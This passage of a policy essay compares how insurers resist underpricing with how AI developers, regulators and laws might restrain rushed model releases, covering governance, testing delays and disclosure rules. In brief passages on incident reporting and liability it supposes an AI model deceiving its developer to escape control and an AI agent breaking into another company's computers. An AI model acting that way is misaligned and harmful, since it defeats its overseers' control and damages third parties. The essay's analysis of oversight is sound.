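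METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded in November that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the proposed test, this counts as an upward revision to the estimated acceleration but not to the risk of catastrophe, which METR agreed was low.

Anthropic's later statements moved in the same direction. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Four days later, Anthropic announced that, based on its forecasts, it had met the threshold. Some of this change may reflect real progress since August rather than a correction.

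An earlier review shows that such cases are hard to score. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. This finding wouldn't count as an upward revision, because a poorly supported estimate may still be right.

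Anthropic has grown very fast, and an outside evaluator has judged that it understated its acceleration. That fits the prediction that faster-growing developers make larger revisions than slower ones, but one company isn't enough to test it. A developer could also have both rapid growth and large revisions without having skipped any precaution. If its research is speeding up quickly, it will probably release better products and grow faster, and its acceleration will be harder to estimate.

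The comparison would also be unfair to developers that give outside evaluators access. METR could question Anthropic's figures because Anthropic showed it the private report. A company that published nothing and gave evaluators no access would have no revisions, so it would look like the most careful developer in the sample. Researchers would need similar access to every company, or would have to treat a refusal as missing data.

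Even with that access, they would have to wait for more data, because five developers publishing two reports a year would produce only ten observations a year. With so few, the correlation between growth and revisions would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, even if repeated reports from one company counted as independent. Harrington and Danzon had about 240 insurers a year, enough for a correlation of 0.13 to be significant. Developers would also have to state their risks more precisely, because nobody can measure the size of an upward revision to a risk described only as "low".

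## What lets an insurer turn business away, and could an AI developer do the same?

National Indemnity, an American insurer of commercial vehicles and liability, let its sales shrink for most of 13 years rather than match prices it thought too low. Its owner accepted the decline and promised that no employee would lose their job because of it. An AI developer could copy parts of this arrangement, and Anthropic's founders may already have enough control to do so. But National Indemnity could sell the same product once prices recovered, while a developer that waits may find its model outdated.

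### An insurer that shrank by 85%

Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway has owned the insurer National Indemnity since 1967. His shareholder letter for 2004, in Berkshire's *Annual Report*, includes a table of 25 years of the insurer's results. The last column shows the underwriting profit or loss on each year's policies, as Berkshire estimated it at the end of 2004.

| Year | Premium ($ millions) | Employees | Expenses (% of premium) | Underwriting result (% of premium) |
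|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 79.6 | 372 | 32.3 | +8.2 |
| 1982 | 52.5 | 323 | 36.7 | −15.3 |
| 1984 | 62.2 | 342 | 35.5 | −17.0 |
| 1986 | 366.2 | 403 | 25.9 | +30.7 |
| 1989 | 98.4 | 320 | 35.9 | +14.8 |
| 1994 | 85.9 | 263 | 34.6 | +4.6 |
| 1999 | 54.5 | 222 | 41.2 | +4.5 |
| 2001 | 161.3 | 254 | 28.8 | −11.6 |
| 2004 | 605.6 | 340 | 22.5 | +5.1 |

National Indemnity's premium fell by 85% between 1986 and 1999, but the company made an underwriting profit in each of those years. The number of employees fell by only 45%, so expenses took up a much larger share of premium. If that share had stayed at its 1986 level, the company would have spent about $8 million less in 1999, which is a rough measure of what it paid to keep people it didn't fully need. When prices rose again, it increased its premium elevenfold in five years with only about 50% more staff.

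Buffett says most insurers can't copy the way of thinking that lets National Indemnity turn business away. Few chief executives want to tell shareholders that sales fell last year and will keep falling. Employees fear for their jobs, so they persuade themselves that the company must accept badly priced business until the market recovers. Buffett promised National Indemnity's staff that he would never fire anyone because of falling sales, which removed that motive.

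A company that makes this promise has to hire carefully in good times. Buffett repeats a story from Tom Murphy, a fellow chief executive, about an employee who wanted to hire an assistant for $20,000 a year. His boss told him to treat it as a $3 million decision, because the assistant would probably stay for life.

The promise can also tempt managers to underprice. Because the company has to pay its staff anyway, an extra policy seems to cost only its claims and commission, so a price too low to cover overheads can look better than no sale. Buffett answers that National Indemnity can tolerate excess overheads but not the loss of discipline that follows underpriced business. The no-layoff promise therefore needed an owner who wouldn't judge managers by their sales. In the same letter, Buffett predicted that falling prices would soon shrink the company again and said he would applaud its manager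 more loudly as it did.

### One survivor, described by its owner

This is weak evidence that restraint is profitable. Buffett chose the example and owned the company, and people don't publish tables like his about insurers that refused to cut prices and then closed.

Starting from 1986 also makes the decline look larger, because that year was the peak of a hard market and National Indemnity's premium had grown almost sixfold in two years. Between 1984 and 1999, the premium fell by only 12% before adjusting for inflation. About three-quarters of the underwriting profit from 1986 to 1999 came from the first three years, so the company owed much of its success to selling a lot of insurance when prices were high.

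National Indemnity also lost money in a soft market. From 1982 to 1984, while its sales grew, it lost between 15% and 19% of its premium on each year's policies. Like many liability insurers at the time, it may have failed to foresee how much claims would rise. An insurer that intends to charge enough can still charge too little if it underestimates the cost of claims.

Berkshire doesn't take the same approach with all its insurers. GEICO, its motor insurer, pursues growth because it has unusually low costs. Losing customers can also have lasting effects. After setting its reserves too low in the early 1970s, GEICO had to raise prices sharply to survive, and its market share fell from 4% in 1975 to 1.8% in 1980. By 1993 it had recovered only to 1.9%, a slow recovery that Buffett blames partly on unwise diversification.

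National Indemnity therefore shows that an insurer can refuse business for many years and survive, but it doesn't show how often this works. Separate evidence that mutuals held back in one soft market gives some support to the idea that ownership matters.

### Targets and the price that staff adjust

Buffett thinks many insurers can work out the right premium but fail to walk away when they can't get it (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). *To Manage the Cycle Effectively, Focus on Underwriters’ Behavior* (Buckle and Carolin, 2024) suggests one way this happens, based on interviews with people who insure engineering and construction projects.

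Many insurers use a pricing model to calculate a technical price, the premium the insurer must charge for a risk to make its intended profit. Special rules often apply to anything sold for less. But several interviewees described colleagues changing the model's inputs until it produced the price they wanted. Suppose the model gives a technical price of 100 and the customer will pay only 90. If the underwriter assumes slightly fewer claims, the technical price falls to 90 and the policy appears to meet it, so the special rules don't apply.

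Buckle and Carolin found a possible sign of this in one insurer's portfolio. The ratio of its prices to the technical price moved with market rates until it approached 100%, then stopped following them. The figures can't show whether the underwriters were lowering the technical price or turning down bad risks, which was the purpose of the rule.

The pressure came largely from sales targets. Insurance Journal's *Soft Commercial Market Ahead* (2024), by the same two consultants, describes how managers respond to good results by aiming for growth, until underwriters' main task is to bring in premium. Many of the underwriters knew the business was unprofitable, and some said so. One recalled that they "just got beaten up if you didn't hit target". Buckle and Carolin sell advice on this problem, and their interviews don't show how common it is.

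Pay can add to the pressure if bonuses depend on sales or early profit. The invented liability policies seemed profitable after one year but had lost money by year 6. A bonus of 10% of their first-year profit would have paid $500,000, while one calculated in year 6 would have paid nothing. GEICO's staff received a profit-sharing bonus averaging 24.3% of salary in 2004, but early profit is a better guide to final profit in motor insurance, where most claims arrive sooner.

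Accounting profit is known too late to serve as a warning, so Buckle and Carolin recommend that managers watch behaviour. Managers can check how staff use the pricing tools, how many deals go to executives for a decision, and whether sales targets are rising while prices fall. They can also ask underwriters what they honestly think of the business. Some ordinary measures make matters worse. For example, judging managers by expenses as a share of premium would have penalised those at National Indemnity in 1999.

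An AI developer's danger threshold could fail the same way as a technical price. A team with a launch date to meet might choose an easier test, or decide after seeing the results that the test didn't measure the real danger. To help detect this, the developer could record every change made to a test after the first results, every exception it grants, and the difference between planned and actual testing time. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI would be well placed to check those records.

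### Who could tell an AI developer to wait?

Anthropic's founders have strong protection from impatient shareholders. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), but its seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote. One exception is that if most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public vote.

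The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. It is designed so that its trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people it affects and its stated public purpose. Together, the trust and this legal duty give Anthropic something like an owner who could accept slower growth.

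They don't ensure that anyone will use that freedom. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. The agreement that governs the Trust wasn't public in October 2026 (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so outsiders couldn't check exactly how secure the Trust's powers were.

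Shareholders with little voting power can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Berkshire, which owned National Indemnity, didn't have this problem because the insurer supplied it with money to invest. Anthropic may need investors again to meet its computing commitments.

OpenAI's controlling owner has more at stake financially. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the company's board through a special share and would keep that control even if it sold its 26% stake, according to a critic's commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). A 10% fall in that value would have cost the Foundation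 about $17 billion, roughly 400 times what it gave in grants that year. The Foundation could put safety first, but a delay that lowered OpenAI's value would reduce what the Foundation could spend on its charitable work.

OpenAI may also face public shareholders. In June 2026 it filed confidentially to go public but had not decided when (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

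Google DeepMind's position is more like National Indemnity's, because its parent company has large profits from other businesses and could afford to let it wait. But Berkshire didn't need National Indemnity's business to grow. A technology company may fear that a rival's AI will take customers from its main business, so it may not want its AI developer to wait even if it can afford the delay.

### Shares instead of jobs

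A no-layoff promise would do little for AI researchers whose main worry is the value of their shares. If an employee holds $3 million in shares and a safety delay lowers the price by 10%, the employee loses $300,000 even though nobody is laid off. The colleagues who decide whether the model is ready may face similar losses.

The amounts are far larger for Anthropic's founders, who each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. A 10% fall would cost each founder $2 billion on paper. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Amodei's 2025 pay at nearly $18 million, so the loss would be more than 100 times that. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which reduces their personal loss to about $400 million but also gives them a charitable reason to want a high share price.

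Shares can encourage caution too, because an employee who must hold them for years would lose money if a serious accident ruined the company. Anthropic's share price also rose after it announced its delay in November 2026, so restraint doesn't always make staff poorer.

A developer could still offer something similar to Buffett's promise. If a delay lowered the share price by 10%, the developer could give employees 11% more shares in future awards, which would restore the value of those awards at the expense of other shareholders. It could also give the people who approve releases more of their pay in cash. It should not pay bonuses for meeting a launch date.

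### Coming back after a refusal

Insurance products hardly change, so an insurer can return to a market it has left. GEICO left New Jersey in 1976, when the state refused to allow the rates it needed. It returned in 2004, after the state had changed its laws, and within months it had about 4% of the market.

A developer can't return after 28 years with the same model. Even a brief fall in relative quality seems to matter. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers' disappointment with some of its models and strong competition from OpenAI. But being somewhat behind was hardly ruinous, since Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in three months.

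Missing a whole generation of models would be worse. If a developer pauses for six weeks and then improves its models as it would have without the pause, it stays six weeks behind its original path. But if AI has doubled the pace of progress, those six weeks are equivalent to 12 at the old pace. The gap will also grow if customers or researchers leave during the pause. A developer can probably withstand a pause of weeks, but it has much less reason than National Indemnity to think it could turn business away for years.

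### Does refusing leave the field to careless rivals?

A senior underwriter told Buckle and Carolin that the terms were bad, "but the competitors wrote it if we did not". In insurance, this is a poor excuse for selling underpriced cover, because when a careful insurer refuses, the careless competitor that sells the cover takes on most of the expected loss.

The same argument is much more serious in AI, because a careless developer's model could harm everyone, including the company that refused to build one like it. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

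The argument is strong against leaving the race but weaker against delaying a release. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are competing, and only the leader's model could cause a catastrophe. The careful developer's model would carry a 2% risk if released on time, or 0.5% after more work. The careless developer's model would carry a 5% risk.

| What the careful developer does | Its chance of leading | Overall risk |
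|---|---|---|
| Releases on time | 50% | 3.5% |
| Delays briefly | 45% | 3.0% |
| Delays for a long time | 30% | 3.7% |
| Delays for a long time, and its rival cuts its own risk to 4.5% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Leaves the race | 0% | 5.0% |

With these invented figures, delay reduces the overall risk as long as the careful developer keeps more than a one-in-three chance of leading, even if its rival doesn't respond. If the rival improves in response, a longer delay is worthwhile. Amodei relies on this response in his "Race to the Top", but he also admits that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. The table leaves out this acceleration, so it makes releasing on time look better than it is.

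The argument also assumes we know which developer is the careful one. If every company believes its rivals would be worse, they can all use it to justify never refusing anything.

### How to write a commitment that might hold

A developer should state in advance what it would refuse to do and what result would make it refuse. Buckle and Carolin advise insurers to set such limits while profits are strong, before anyone has a target to meet. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he gives no test for deciding this. A better commitment might say that the company won't release a model until a named outside team has tried for 30 days to get past its safeguards and failed. This would delay a release without taking the company out of the race, so it largely avoids the worry about careless rivals.

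A precise commitment can still be too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait wholly inadequate. If there are six more generations, as he supposes, the waits would total only 84 days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and has said it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

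The commitment should also name who can waive it, and that shouldn't be the people responsible for the launch. At Anthropic the obvious choice is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with technical advice from the company's own evaluators. A waiver is the best answer to the fear of careless rivals, because the company can ask for permission to go ahead if one is about to take the lead, instead of weakening its policy in advance. The waiver should expire after a few months so that an emergency exception doesn't become the new standard.

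The company should publish its reasons both when it refuses and when it waives a refusal. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. Outsiders could judge this claim better if the company published each decision with an estimate of the revenue or lead it gave up, and later reported whether the delay had uncovered anything. For a waiver, it should publish its evidence that a rival was careless, so that the rival can dispute it. Competitors could take advantage of an announced delay, and technical details might help them, so the company may have to withhold some reasons for a few weeks.

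A developer also has to be able to afford to refuse. Murphy's rule about hiring applies well to computing contracts too, since a developer that wants to be able to pause should be careful about what it promises to buy in good times. Suppose Anthropic's commitments of about $800 billion fell due evenly over eight years. Six weeks of payments would come to about $12 billion, a small part of the $131 billion it held before its listing, but a full year would come to $100 billion. During a pause, Anthropic could use the chips to serve existing customers, and it could negotiate contracts that let it postpone deliveries or resell capacity. Money set aside for a pause keeps a careful developer in business, so that it doesn't permanently lose the market to others by refusing.

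Finally, a promise to match rivals should only raise a company's standards. National Indemnity priced to make a profit and, in Buffett's words, "not to match our most optimistic competitor". Suppose three developers test their models for three, four and six weeks. If each is allowed to match the least careful, all three can end up at three weeks, whereas a promise to match the most careful would bring them all to six. A company that then moved to eight would lose no ground, because the other two would have to follow. The promise should cover only safeguards that outside evaluators consider effective, or companies could force useless ones on each other.

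Upward matching constrains careless rivals only if they agree to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) left most of its proposed slowdown to coordination between companies and governments, and noted that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported that major developers backed Amodei's call. But a company gives up nothing by supporting a general slowdown until it has to delay a particular model, and a developer that hasn't promised anything can still test for only two weeks.

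## What has restrained underpricing from outside, and what would restrain AI developers?

Outside restraints have done more to ensure that insurers can cover their losses than to stop them underpricing. Since the mid-1990s, American insurers that take more risk have had to hold more capital, but soft markets have continued. The restraints on AI developers are newer and mostly weaker. California and New York require developers to publish safety policies and follow them, and the EU also requires them to reduce serious risks. The US government reviews new models under a framework it hasn't published.

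### Capital rules

US regulators use a formula to work out how much capital an insurer needs. For property and liability insurers it is, leaving out some small adjustments:

required capital = R0 + √(R1² + R2² + R3² + R4² + R5² + Rcat²)

- R0 covers risks from insurance companies it owns.
- R1 and R2 cover losses on bonds and on shares.
- R3 covers people who owe the insurer money and may not pay.
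- R4 covers reserves that prove too low.
- R5 covers new policies that prove too cheap.
- Rcat covers hurricanes and earthquakes.

The formula takes a square root because the six kinds of loss under the square root are unlikely to happen at the same time. Regulators then compare the insurer's actual capital with half of the result, called the authorised control level.

| Capital as a share of the authorised control level | What happens |
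|---|---|
| 200% or more | Usually nothing |
| 150% to 200% | The insurer must submit a plan to recover |
| 100% to 150% | The regulator examines the insurer and can order changes |
| 70% to 100% | The regulator may take control |
| Below 70% | The regulator must take control |

Suppose an insurer has no R0 risk, and its other charges are $10 million, $20 million, $10 million, $60 million, $40 million and $30 million. The formula gives $81.9 million, so the authorised control level is $40.9 million. If the insurer has $100 million of capital, it holds 244% of that level and can carry on as before.

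That result depends on the insurer setting its reserves accurately. Suppose the $60 million charge for reserves is a fifth of the $300 million the insurer has set aside. If it should have set aside $330 million, its true capital is only $70 million and the charge should be $66 million. The ratio then falls to 162%, which would require the insurer to submit a plan. Setting reserves too low therefore raises the capital an insurer reports and lowers the capital it needs.

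Cutting prices can also lower the requirement at first, because the formula measures new business by its premium. An insurer that cuts its prices by 10% and keeps every customer has the same risks but a smaller requirement for them.

Even so, capital gives owners a reason to charge more. In the earlier case where claims were usually 80 per policy but occasionally 200, owners with nothing to lose would accept any price above 80, although the expected cost was 92. If regulators make them put in capital of k for each policy, they lose that money when the insurer fails. The lowest price they will accept then becomes 80 + k/9, ignoring the cost of tying up the money. Capital of 54 raises it to 86, as a franchise value of 54 did. But capital also pays claims, so at that price it reduces the amount left unpaid when claims are 200 from 114 to 60.

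Browne and colleagues found that the US industry had become much stronger financially since 1970, and they credit the capital rules of the mid-1990s and the closer supervision that followed. They didn't test this explanation against others, such as rising share prices. The rules didn't end underpricing, since signs of it among malpractice insurers were clearest in 1997–99, after the rules were in place.

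### Paying a failed insurer's claims

If an American insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays most of its customers' claims up to a limit. Harrington, in *Public Policy and Property-Liability Insurance*, described the system as it stood in the early 1990s. Most states capped payments at $300,000 per claim or less, but covered injured workers in full. Every state except New York raised the money after a failure by charging the surviving insurers a percentage of their premiums, usually no more than 1% or 2% a year.

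These funds protect people who couldn't have known their insurer was weak, but they also reward the weak insurer. Suppose an insurer with no capital sells the same policy, with expected claims of 92, for 85. Without a fund, a careful customer would refuse it, because the insurer will leave 115 unpaid in one case out of ten, which reduces the policy's value to 80.5. If a fund pays everything the insurer can't, the policy is worth 92. The customer then gains 7 on average and the insurer's owners gain 4.5, while the surviving insurers lose 11.5.

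Harrington thought it highly probable that the funds had contributed to the failures of the 1980s, but said it would be very difficult or impossible to separate their effect from other causes. Harrington proposed protecting customers less, especially businesses that could check an insurer's finances or pay a broker to do so. About ten states had already limited cover for commercial customers according to their wealth. Harrington also suggested that customers might bear about 10% of their losses. In the example, bearing a tenth of the unpaid claims would cost the customer only 1.15 on average, so the cheap policy would still attract anyone who didn't mind the risk.

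One advantage of collecting the money after a failure is that the owners of sound insurers have a reason to press regulators to catch reckless rivals early, because they pay part of the unexpected bill. A fund that collected premiums in advance would weaken that motive.

### What an AI developer would have to pay

The closest counterpart to the capital rules for insurers is liability law, which can make a developer pay for harm. But damages beyond what the developer can pay give it no further reason to take care. Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI requires a developer to hold capital or buy insurance against a catastrophe.

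Most injured people would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that this isn't enough and favours no-fault liability for catastrophes, so that victims wouldn't have to prove the developer was careless. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Trout attributes the fall to better technology and safety practices, which insurers' engineers helped to spread. The fall began well after the law changed, so it is at best suggestive evidence that liability reduced injuries.

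The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would partly do this. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That would cover an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, but perhaps not a person who deliberately used a model to make a weapon.

Under a capital rule for developers, regulators couldn't measure the liabilities accurately, a problem Harrington also saw in the plans for insurers. Insurance regulators at least have decades of claims to work from. If an AI disaster would cost $5 trillion, its expected cost is $5 billion at a probability of 0.1% and $50 billion at 1%, and nobody has the data to tell which probability is right. A developer also couldn't set aside $5 trillion, but a rule could still force it to keep, say, $50 billion available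 for victims, so that its owners couldn't promise all its money to suppliers.

AI developers may already have an informal guaranty fund in the form of an expected government rescue. Such an expectation can make a company less cautious, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard." If the US government came to see a leading developer as too important to fail, taxpayers would pay for its failure, whereas a guaranty fund collects the money from surviving insurers.

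### Approving plans in advance

Lloyd's of London goes further than most regulators by reviewing what insurers intend to sell. Each business that trades there, called a syndicate, must submit a plan for the coming year, including how much it will sell and at what prices. Lloyd's can reject the plan or make the syndicate sell less. It has good reason to be strict, because members pay into a Central Fund that can cover claims a failed member can't pay, so underpricing by one syndicate can leave other members paying for its losses.

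In 2018, after losing £2 billion the year before, Lloyd's told syndicates to fix or abandon the worst-performing tenth of their business. Its combined ratio fell from 104.5% that year to 102.1% in 2019 and, after a jump in 2020 because of the pandemic, to 93.5% in 2021. The order probably helped, but commercial insurance rates were rising steeply around the world at the same time, and insurers outside Lloyd's benefited too. When the market softened again, Lloyd's couldn't keep prices up.

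A reviewer depends on the assumptions in a syndicate's plan. A syndicate that wants to grow can forecast slightly fewer claims, as underwriters do when they adjust a pricing model to justify a sale. Lloyd's can compare the forecast with the syndicate's past results, so it is more likely than a reviewer with only one year's plan to notice that the forecast is too low.

American states have also required insurers to get their prices approved, but often to keep them low. Harrington reports that 15 groups of insurers left South Carolina's car insurance market in 1990, mainly because of the regulatory environment. An approval system can encourage underpricing if the people running it answer to voters who want cheap cover. An AI regulator could face similar pressure to approve a product that is popular or would keep the country ahead.

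### Review before release in the United States

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a review that was supposed to be voluntary. Developers share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days (*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*).

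The order rules out compulsory licensing. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested a system like the one for new medicines, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the industry and other parts of the White House objected. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But it points out that the order creates a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

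Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that the government had other means of enforcement. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is now "voluntary" in name only.

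The government can therefore stop a release, which is a stronger power than Lloyd's has over any single policy. But developers have no published standard to plan around. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still secret and that it was unclear which models it covered. Heath argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

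Secrecy weakens the review as a restraint on competition. A developer will find it easier to spend eight weeks on testing if it knows its rivals must too. If the standard is unpublished, it can't be sure of that, and may suspect that a rival with better political connections will get through in two weeks.

In September, the White House also obtained safety promises from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline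 for finishing their work.

Hiring auditors alone won't achieve much. According to Harrington, leading accounting firms audited Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty, three large American liability insurers that failed in the 1980s. A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for compulsory audits and for safety standards set by the government, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

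### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows the main differences, as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developer needs approval | Government can block a dangerous model | Model must meet government standards, and government can block it |
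| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Notable feature | Full licensing system | No binding federal safety standards | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* called that version "a visibility bill at heart", though it also included an emergency power. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two bills.

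The MONITOR and SAFE bills would weaken Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its promise to pause, because its American rivals would face the same requirements. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsored the MONITOR Act, made a similar point in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), arguing that legislation was needed to require independent monitors at all companies.

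The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow. It could also require them to keep a certain amount of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. If companies proposed their own limits, the effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject loose ones.

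Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. Lloyd's reviews plans once a year because insurance products change slowly, but AI developers could release several generations of models before the new standards took effect. The bill also has only one Republican backer.

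### Publishing old estimates beside new ones

American insurers have to report, in Schedule P of their annual accounts, their current estimate of the claims from each of the last ten years alongside their earlier estimates. Anyone can therefore see whether an insurer keeps having to add to its reserves. Researchers have used such figures to look for underpricing, and customers or investors could too.

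Disclosure didn't reveal the problems at Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty in time. Harrington reports that all three had the top rating from AM Best, the main agency that rated insurers, almost until regulators stepped in. By the end of 1989, guaranty funds had collected nearly $900 million for their customers. The three companies had expanded quickly into risky kinds of cover, such as toxic waste liability, so their past results were a poor guide to their new policies. Harrington also thinks that much of the shortfall came from an unpredictable rise in claims. If so, even honestly reported figures would have given little warning.

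AI developers have no equivalent of Schedule P. Three bodies of law require some disclosure, and they differ in whether they also set a minimum safety standard.

| | Main duty | Who decides what is safe enough? | Can duties depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer | Yes, if the developer's framework allows it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The developer | Yes, in the same way |
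| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | The law sets a general duty, which the European Commission enforces | No |
| EU code of practice | Set limits on risk and go ahead only within them | The developer at first, but the Commission can challenge it | Not explicitly |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or what results are acceptable. It also forbids misleading statements about these risks. A developer can drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law allows a competitor clause on the same terms.

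SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size. They are capped at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The greater harm may be to the company's reputation, or to employees who would otherwise have to lie.

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and follows California's law closely. It takes effect in January 2027 and puts the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That department also regulates New York's insurers, so the officials responsible will have colleagues who analyze insurers' loss development.

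Both state laws require developers to report serious safety incidents but define them narrowly. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws with an earlier federal proposal and notes that the state definitions mostly require actual harm, such as death or injury. The definitions also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. If a model broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the incident might therefore not count unless the model had also deceived its developer. Insurers learn a lot from small claims, and the closest equivalent for AI developers is near misses like this one.

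The EU's law is the only one of the three that sets a minimum standard, though a vague one. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce it, whatever their rivals do. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Three percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 would be about $1 billion.

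The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, makes the duty more precise. A signatory writes down how much risk it will accept and can't go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. It must also update its report to the Commission if it has reason to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds. This updating is the closest equivalent to loss development in any of these laws, but the full reports aren't public, so outsiders can't compare one company's record with another's.

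Lawmakers could copy Schedule P quite directly by requiring every developer to publish estimates of a few defined risks for each model, then publish new estimates for the same model a year later. For example, a developer might estimate how many hours an expert would need to get past the model's safeguards against biological weapons. If its estimate fell from 200 hours to 12, the developer would be expected to explain the change, even if no attack had taken place.

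### Minimum prices

One remedy for competitive underpricing is to forbid low prices. After the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, several US states passed "flex-rating" laws that required insurers to get approval for price changes larger than a set percentage. Harrington says the stated purpose was to limit price-cutting in soft markets and so avoid the shortages that followed. Harrington doubted that minimum prices would work better than supervising insurers' risks, partly because minimum prices could suppress competition.

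A minimum price makes some buyers pay more even when no insurer is being reckless. Suppose a regulator sets a minimum of 100 for a group of customers whose claims cost 100 on average. The careful half cost 80 and the other half cost 120. A careful customer who could have bought cover for about 80 plus expenses must pay at least 100. An insurer with unusually low costs can't pass on its savings either.

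Insurers can also compete in ways that a minimum price doesn't restrict, such as lowering the deductible, as in the earlier wind cover example. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to approve the policy terms, and then insurers' choice of customers.

The equivalent for AI developers would be a minimum amount of testing or a compulsory delay. An eight-week minimum would remove the advantage of testing for only two weeks. It would also hold back a company that had learned to do the same work in four, and a company in a hurry could spend the eight weeks on easy tests. A rule about results, such as requiring that an outside team fail to get past the safeguards, would be harder to evade. But the regulator would need a good test, and developers have found good tests hard to design even for their own use.

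### Could liability insurers police AI developers?

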